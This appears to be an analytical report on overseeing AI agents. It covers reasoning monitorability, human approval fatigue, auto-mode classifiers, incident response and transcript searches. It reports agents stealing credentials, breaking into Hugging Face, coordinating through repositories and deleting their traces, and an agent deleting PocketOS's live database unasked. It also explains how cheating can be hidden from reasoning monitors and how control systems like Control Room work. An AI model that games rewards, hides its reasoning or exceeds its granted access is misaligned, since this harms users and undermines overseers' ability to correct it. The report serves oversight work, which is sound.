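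There are too few runs without stated suspicion for a useful comparison with those in which the model writes that it suspects a test. At 96%, only about 40 runs in every thousand lack such a statement, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those without writing so. Transcripts of ordinary work are better evidence of how an agent behaves at work, which is one more reason for deployers to keep them.

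### Training models to reason legibly

Many researchers fear that if developers responded to less informative reasoning by rewarding models for writing honest reasoning, this would teach the models concealment. OpenAI has committed to not putting direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models.

In a hypothetical example, a model earns 1 point for a task that appears solved. An honest attempt works half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average, while cheating always appears to work and earns 1. The developer then either deducts 1 point when the reasoning mentions cheating or adds 0.3 points whenever a monitor can correctly tell from the reasoning what the model did.

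| What the model does | No training on reasoning | Penalty for mentioning cheating | Bonus for informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and says so | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cheats and says so | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Cheats and says nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model gets the most reward by cheating without writing about it. The developer would see the suspicious reasoning disappear and might believe that the cheating had stopped too. Training can also put pressure on the reasoning when nobody grades it. OpenAI noted in 2025 that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards.

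The reply is that some forms of training need not have this effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, according to which OpenAI is looking for methods that "encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation". The bonus in the table is an example, since it rewards the model for being open about whatever it did. But cheating openly still earns the highest reward. If the developer then deducts a point for each admitted cheat, the reward for cheating openly falls to 0.3, and cheating silently earns the most again. The developer would have to correct the cheating by a method that does not depend on the confession, such as repairing the tasks that allow it. It would also need to know what the model did in enough cases to award the bonus correctly.

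Experience so far doesn't settle whether grading a model's reasoning during training makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI investigated a case where it had done this by accident and concluded that the mistake probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. But *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Claude models long had much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and suggests that Anthropic's own accidental training on reasoning may be the cause.

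Astra's written reasoning is now as hard to monitor as Claude's, although OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on that reasoning. OpenAI attributes the change to Astra being more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for that explanation and suggests other causes, including a design feature that lets Astra do more computation before it writes (OpenAI thinks the effect is small) and training data full of discussions about laboratories reading chains of thought. Under either explanation, avoiding direct pressure on the reasoning has not been enough to keep it informative.

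That strengthens the case for experiments with the gentler kinds of training, but it does not yet justify using them on models that companies rely on. OpenAI admits to "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will work. A model that had learned to conceal misbehavior could produce the same clean reasoning as one that had learned to behave, so a developer would need an independent way to tell them apart to know whether the training had succeeded.

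## What human reviewers and approvers can manage

When an agent's written reasoning is unreliable, people have to judge its actions themselves, and many companies already depend on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But people get tired and have other work to do, and several studies from 2026 measure how much they miss.

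### Approving, supervising and judging flags

A person can approve an agent's action beforehand, supervise the agent as it works, or judge a flagged action afterwards. If the agent files expense claims, the approver is the employee who clicks "allow" before it submits one. A supervisor watches the agent work through the receipts and interrupts if it goes wrong. The person who judges a flagged claim may work in another department and know nothing about the trip it covers.

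| Job | Time | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Seconds per request, often many times a day | What the action will do, and whether the user wanted it | To refuse one action without giving up the task |
| Supervising a run | Attention for as long as the agent works | The plan, and what normal progress looks like | To pause or redirect the agent at once |
| Judging a flag | Minutes to hours per case | The task, its limits, the systems involved and how agents misbehave | To stop related runs, revoke access and hold up a restart |

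The first two jobs usually belong to the same user, who also has their own work to do. Whoever judges flags has more time but less context. OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on 27 June, when they misjudged the agents' activity.

### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some rejections are probably just from users who want the work done differently, but users evidently read plans more closely than commands.

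Many users have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the true figures are probably worse.

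Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Neither of these easily explains the decline within a session.

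People do better when they understand what they are being asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these, taking about eight seconds per decision. They also distinguished among the unrequested actions. While 88% allowed a call to the airport, only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

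The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the wording of the requests probably explains part of the gap. Yan's requests described each action in ordinary language, whereas coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine whatever commands the script contains.

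### Watching a run

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.

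Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help. The interruption rate shows that users steer the agent, but it doesn't measure how often they prevent harm.

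Interviews suggest that few people watch agents closely during a run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. The developers put much effort into instructions and joint planning before a run, and into review afterwards, but rarely monitored the run itself. When they did, they glanced at the log or noticed that the agent was taking unusually long. This made some sense, because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents, which a person can do without watching constantly.

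Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Nobody can approve each of several hundred steps. In Claude Code, the model partly made up for this by asking for clarification more often on complex tasks, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. This helps when instructions are vague, but an agent that wrongly treats an action as allowed has no reason to ask.

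### Reviewing finished work

The best controlled evidence on reviewing an agent's work afterwards comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but violated a written requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to close a case.

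Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

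A reviewer who judges flags starts with a reason for suspicion, which these participants lacked, and so should do better than 39%. But most flags are false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed, and a series of harmless cases could dull the reviewer's attention, as the correct task apparently dulled the participants'.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used shortcuts that would be risky after an incident. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also found it much harder to understand code they had not written, and had to review it again after each correction. The July agents had spent days trying to fool a test's scorer, so a reviewer who trusted the score would have relied on the result the agents were trying to manipulate.

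Reviewers can rarely read everything in the logs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe five agents working together on a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, it would take about half an hour to read.

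### Delegated discretion

Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory who were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The team ran the agents on prepared tasks and then examined the outputs, records and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then combine them. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed an automatic check. When the researchers examined its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, one that happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

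Passi and Singh attribute such cases to what they call delegated discretion. A person who gives an agent a goal hands over both the work and the judgement about how to do it. An employee who asks an agent to file a trip's expenses has implicitly let it decide what to do about an illegible date. Checking that the total is right does not reveal what the agent decided.

They conclude that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing what it does, controlling how it works, and intervening in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Without that account, reviewers may not be able to tell when to intervene.

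The fieldwork covers cases from a specialised setting, so it cannot establish how often agents take such shortcuts. The shortcuts were also easier to catch in this laboratory, because its scientists knew the correct method and examining agents was their job. A busy office worker would probably have accepted the answer about the flies. The fieldwork does suggest that reviewers can check for a few signs that only correct work would produce. In another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. This check can still miss errors, because the plot would look normal even if the labels were shifted by a single video frame.

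### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", largely because of how agents are designed. Users must pursue their own goals and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. Because the agent does the work, users get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. Their weaker judgements may then affect the next model. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success in training, models could learn from tired users' approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

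The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. She argued that an automated system leaves its operator only the rare and difficult situations, and takes away the routine work that would have prepared them for those situations. Researchers later found that people who only monitor a system lose track of its state and struggle to take over. They also documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

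The findings on attention apply well to the oversight of agents. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant over a single session, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants lost the benefit of a warning after one correct task. The case for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of the recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to do their work, including self-reports and a study of brain activity in essay writers. Neither is strong evidence about people who review agents' transcripts.

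Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, so losing programming skill would presumably make reviewers less effective. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others. A single session with 36 people could easily miss a slow decline, so we won't know whether frequent delegation erodes reviewers' skill until somebody follows the same reviewers for months.

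A reviewer can usually pause an agent and read its record at leisure, whereas the operator of a failing plant may have to take manual control within minutes. But a plant has a known normal state and the same instruments every day, while agents take on varied tasks and developers replace the underlying model every few months, so a reviewer's sense of what is normal goes out of date.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This is a good reply, though the habits of experienced Claude Code users suggest that some adaptation is happening. The argument is most convincing for people who supervise agents doing what used to be their own job. A full-time reviewer of flags gets daily practice in judging agents,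 but may lose touch with the underlying work. (Passi co-wrote this paper, *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study, so their agreement is not that of three independent groups.)

### Should companies keep asking for approval?

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Another AI model, called a classifier, now checks risky tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. After the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

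When Anthropic ran the classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown its testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of them. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, so a second check by someone who clicks "allow" by habit adds almost nothing.

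Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

The argument for keeping approvals is that the user knows things the classifier does not. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. The user could have quickly clarified what they had authorised. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) adds that human involvement lets people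 contribute preferences and expertise as well as correct errors. An approval also records who authorised an action. Shi and DiFranzo found that agents' records often leave this unclear.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) accepts that constant approvals do not work but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

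The evidence favours having agents ask users for approval much less often and ask better questions. About 0.8% of the customers' tool calls that Anthropic studied appeared irreversible. If agents asked only about those, a user would see roughly one request for every 125 actions. Each request could state the action's effect in plain language and ask whether the user intended it. Somebody would still have to identify those calls, and Anthropic relied on Claude's classifications to estimate the 0.8%. Agents should also ask before some reversible actions, such as reading private messages.

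But fewer requests do not guarantee better answers. For a second group in Yan's study, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, slightly less than participants who answered all 18 requests. The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so the result might differ over a working day.

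### Help for reviewers, tested and untested

Yan also tested having users set rules in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about, perhaps because having set rules made them feel protected.

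| Support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automatic screening of requests | Far better than testers at catching dangerous commands (Anthropic); fewer requests, but no better human decisions (Yan) |
| Rules that users write in advance | Worse protection than approving each action (Yan) |
| Checkpoints during a task | 48 people preferred them to confirming at the end, in a study that Salerno and colleagues cite |
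| Showing people their results | Resolved defects rose from 28% to 51% between rounds, though practice may explain part of this (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Planted errors, or "canaries" | Anthropic's experiment shows that they can measure attention, but not that they improve it |
| Breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI | Mitchell and colleagues propose these on the basis of research into other kinds of work |
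| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | A new and untested proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |

Canaries look especially useful for people who judge flags. If the small firm in the earlier example planted one realistic harmful transcript a week, about one flag in eight would deserve escalation instead of one in 110. The firm would also learn how often its reviewer misses a harmful transcript, and the exercise would take perhaps ten minutes a week.

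Monitoring the reviewers themselves is harder to justify. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart rate and eye movements did not reliably show who was reviewing well. Time was more informative. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 when they did not, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change how they work to score well on the measure.

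How much review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A deployer that compares agents on accuracy alone could need a third more reviewing time than it planned.

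These aids do not help a reviewer who lacks the power to act. Passi and Singh want deployers to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to count these tasks as part of the job. Otherwise, users may be blamed for failures they could not prevent. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep the overseer separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. A reviewer who has to meet a release schedule, like the one that reportedly took priority at OpenAI, has a reason to dismiss even a clear alert.

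## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Reviewers with the authority to act on a flag need to act in a sensible order. They confirm the flag, decide what to do, end the run, revoke credentials, isolate systems, preserve evidence and tell those affected. Later they restore the systems and approve a restart. These steps overlap, and rushing one can spoil another. In the best-documented example, OpenAI's response to the alert of 19 July 2026 widened over ten days.

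| Date | What OpenAI stopped, removed or locked away |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board, removed 22 administrator accounts and cut off the research sandboxes' outgoing network traffic |
| By 23 July | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down, and locked away the weights (the trained parameters) |
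| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more, little-used version from the same family |

### Confirming the flag and deciding

Confirming a flag means checking whether the agent did what the flag suggests. OpenAI automates much of this for its internal agents, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, including an investigative agent, before any human response. Responders can take too long to confirm a flag, or stop checking once they find an innocent-sounding source, as the on-call staff apparently did in June.

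*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding when an AI model proves dangerous after release, notes that security teams may delay stopping an intruder to learn who they are and what they want. An organisation has much less to gain from watching its own agent this way, because it already holds the transcript.

In August 2026 OpenAI limited how long staff may take to confirm an alert. Its rules set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, with a page at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. Those paged may end the experiment. If responders cannot conclusively establish within a separate 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, though SecurityWeek describes the pause as required. OpenAI was also developing a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody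 answered the page.

The July timeline suggests what the rules could achieve. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. If both half-hours had been used in full, the pause would have come an hour after the alert, 100 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. On 11 July, an hour would still have been too long to keep Hugging Face's credentials from spreading.

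The best feature of the rules is that doubt now leads to a pause. They protect less against a confident mistake like the one in June. OpenAI should specify that knowing where an alert came from does not make it a false alarm.

Pauses also delay development work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. A responder who expects that much delay has a motive to conclude that the alarm is false.

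O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may stop a model. They point to the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line. In one of their scenarios, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep at five in the morning, and the leader of the security team shuts the model down without them. For the fastest failures, they would let software stop the model without waiting for human approval. In 2012, for example, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in under an hour.

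### Ending the run

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that safeguards must work as fast as the agents. In November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. A monitor can stop a job by sending its ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again.

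If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all the requests it governs until the service returns. This design is sensible after July, when agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security tool, because an agent that disabled Control Room would cut itself off. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room could also halt harmless research. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while OpenAI's customer services have separate means of taking a model offline.

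Control Room cuts off the model, but a program the agent has already started may keep running, as may have happened in July. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady pace, it would have deleted about 16,000 of them during a 35-second delay. If it had launched the whole deletion with one command, blocking the model's next output would not have saved any files.

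Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose an expense agent pays claims and then records the payments, and a responder stops it when it has paid 120 claims but recorded only 100. The accounts now show 20 paid claims as unpaid, and the next run will pay them again. If the suspected fault can wait a few seconds, it is better to let the agent record the payments it has already made before stopping it. Otherwise, the responder should stop the agent at once and compare the payments with the accounts before anyone runs it again.

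When OpenAI's monitoring blocks a customer's agent, the customer has to help stop it. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers to send no further actions from the affected conversation, not to retry the work automatically, and to preserve the tool calls and other records. The block may arrive after the model has delivered some of its output, so the customer's software could already be acting on that output. Customers can set up an automatic alert, but OpenAI warns that this does not turn on automatic stopping. The monitoring does not cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the interfaces developers use to reach OpenAI's models.

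### What the agent leaves behind

Ending a run does not remove the accounts, files and programs the agent has created, or take back what it has shared. At 16:48 on 19 July, an agent created an administrator account on Artifactory. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs. Anyone with its password could have used it in the meantime.

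Deleting accounts does not stop an agent that can make new ones. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to certify credentials as genuine, which let them issue themselves administrator access at any time. The key remained in shared storage, and later agents used it to regain access on 19 July. Responders in this position have to replace the key and every credential the agents may have seen. Doing so carelessly can break the services that depend on those credentials or lock the responders out.

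Copied information is harder to deal with. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but doing so doesn't delete the copies of private code that agents had downloaded. Responders can erase the copies they know about, but they can rarely prove that no others exist.

Isolation limits the damage while responders look for such remnants. Blocking only the known routes had failed in early July. On 20 July OpenAI began by stopping all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes, and it later removed Artifactory from them. This probably interrupted a good deal of harmless research, but it was still the better choice because the responders had no complete list of the routes out.

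Cleaning up can destroy evidence, and agents may do some of the cleanup themselves. OpenAI's timeline records that computing jobs and storage created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs. It does not identify who deleted them, though the agents seem more likely than the responders.

OpenAI handled the agents' files on an outside storage service more carefully, removing them from public view but preserving them. If responders had deleted the files to protect the public, they would have lost the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two incidents.

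### Telling those affected

OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials before it knew that its own agents had stolen them. This was the right order because an affected company needs to know immediately which passwords to change and which systems to check, and it can act without waiting for agreement on the cause.

Hasty explanations often need correcting, as Anthropic's first diagnosis of its own incidents did. A public warning can also help attackers if it describes an unrepaired weakness. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, and helped test the repairs. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer withdrawing a model should first contact the customers whose safety depends on the model, so that they can switch to another system or to human staff. Some laws also set deadlines for telling the authorities.

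### Restoring and restarting

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which fixes its cause. OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, but that did not change the agents' behaviour. After 19 July the company rebuilt the affected cluster of machines, the database and the storage from scratch. Rebuilding takes longer than removing the changes responders know about, but it also removes many they have missed.

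OpenAI now restarts work one type at a time, with conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk hacking tests were not automatically allowed to resume. The company also plans to specify who may approve a restoration, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally with outsiders taking part, before a model capable of catastrophic failure is redeployed. They describe a similar process in vaccine trials. When a participant falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and makes a recommendation, which regulators review. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 trials. The process is slow, but the company that wants to resume doesn't make the final decision.

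Contracts can discourage a developer from taking a model offline. A developer that has promised its customers near-constant service may owe them money for every day the model is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions for serious incidents into these contracts.

### The PocketOS deletion

Few deployers have OpenAI's resources, and some incidents are over before anyone can respond. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway hosted the database, and its head of solutions, Abdelwahab, later gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

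The two accounts agree on the main facts. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway carried out at once. Crane says this took nine seconds.

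Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. It gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab are partly talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restricted *where* a token worked, for example to one project or environment, and Crane also wanted to restrict *what* it could do. A token confined to the test environment should have protected the live database.

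Once the agent had sent the request, no person could have stopped it in time. The useful opportunities came earlier:

- Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and says he would never have stored it there had he known its powers.
- Cursor could have held the command until the user approved it. Its standing instructions told the agent not to take destructive steps unasked, but an instruction does not block anything.
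- Railway could have delayed the deletion. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo one, but the older route that the agent used did not.

Railway was best placed to prevent the loss, because a delay works regardless of which agent sends the request or what assumptions led to it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that route.

Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and the recorded command is much better evidence. Crane and Railway each had reasons to stress the other's failings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

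Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, as customers arrived to collect their cars, Crane helped the rental businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

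On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. The data was missing for about three days, and the recovery came too late to help the rental businesses that Saturday. PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered database with the data customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend.

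### Between continuing and full shutdown

A company that can only leave an agent running or shut it down will hesitate to act on a weak suspicion. The 2023 paper *Deployment corrections* describes options between these two, though it focuses mainly on models that customers access over the internet. Its five categories of response also suit agents, as a hypothetical expense agent shows.

| Restriction | Applied to the expense agent | What can still go wrong |
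|---|---|---|
| Users | Only finance staff may start it | A finance employee's run fails in the same way |
| Frequency | It may file 20 claims an hour | One of the 20 is very large |
| Capabilities | It may draft claims but not submit them | Staff approve a faulty draft |
| Uses | It may not handle claims above £500 | It makes many small errors |
| Shutdown | Nobody may use it | Staff file claims by hand, and wrong payments remain |

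Companies can combine these restrictions, and software can apply some of them automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, which can break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

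Milder measures make sense when responders know the cause. If the expense agent misreads only handwritten receipts, responders don't need to stop it from reading printed ones. When the cause is unknown, a partial restriction may leave the fault in place. In one of the paper's scenarios, an automatic limit shuts out most customers but keeps the model available to essential ones. The strange outputs continue, and staff then shut the model down completely.

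For an agent with wide access, it is safer to begin with a broad pause and relax it as the cause becomes clear. OpenAI did this with network access on 20 July. But it paused single runs of the model before widening the pause to the whole model family, and took six days to stop all training and use. Staufer and colleagues found business platforms that offered only a complete stop, so many deployers would have to build milder options in advance.

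### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could cut off access to its model because the model had never left the company and only a few employees used it. Even so, OpenAI found the last version six days after reporting that it had shut down the model family.

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of copies to search. People may have downloaded the weights, altered them and passed them on. They can run their copies without the developer's approval, so nothing like Control Room can block them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A closed model presents the same problems once somebody has stolen its weights.

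A developer can still withdraw the download and publish a warning. The person running the agent can stop it, and affected companies can cancel credentials or block its traffic. Each of these measures stops one agent or protects one target, but every other copy keeps working.

An open model can also force a company to withdraw a closed one. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters have prevented misuse of its model for six months. Then another company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise prompts that get past the first company's filters. The first company cannot recall the leaked model, so it has to take its own offline.

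## Searching old transcripts for missed incidents

Containment deals with the runs somebody has noticed. Earlier runs of the same agent may have done the same thing unnoticed, and the people affected may still not know. After the Hugging Face break-in, several developers searched their stored transcripts for similar cases.

### How to search for earlier cases

Suppose a company discovers that its expense agent changed the date on a receipt so that a claim would meet a deadline. Before searching old transcripts for similar incidents, the company has to define what counts as similar. A search for altered dates is easy, but it would miss a run in which the agent lowered an amount to stay under a spending limit. A search for any fact changed so that a claim would pass covers both, though these cases take more judgement to recognise.

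In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models trying to solve hard tasks with strategies their developer did not want. The definition affects what a search finds, because a search for break-ins would miss an agent that posts a user's picture on a public website.

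Next, the company chooses which runs to search, for example every run that used the same model. A filter that takes little compute then narrows the set, and an AI model reads the transcripts that remain. A keyword filter for "deadline" would miss any run in which the agent never wrote the word. Comparing the date in each photograph with the date on the claim would work better, because it does not depend on what the agent wrote.

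Finally, people read the likely cases and decide which are real. They can miss real ones too. When automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks at Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Anthropic's scans

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its first full search covered 141,006 runs, only six of which involved a break-in. A review of a random tenth of those runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶).

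Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

Anthropic responded quickly, but its haste made the search less thorough. To get through so many transcripts, it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April and presented the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have reached the internet, so readers could not have known that the list was incomplete.

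Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This filter was sensible because an agent needs a connection to attack an outside system, whatever reasons it gives. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass picked out, about 1.9% of the total.

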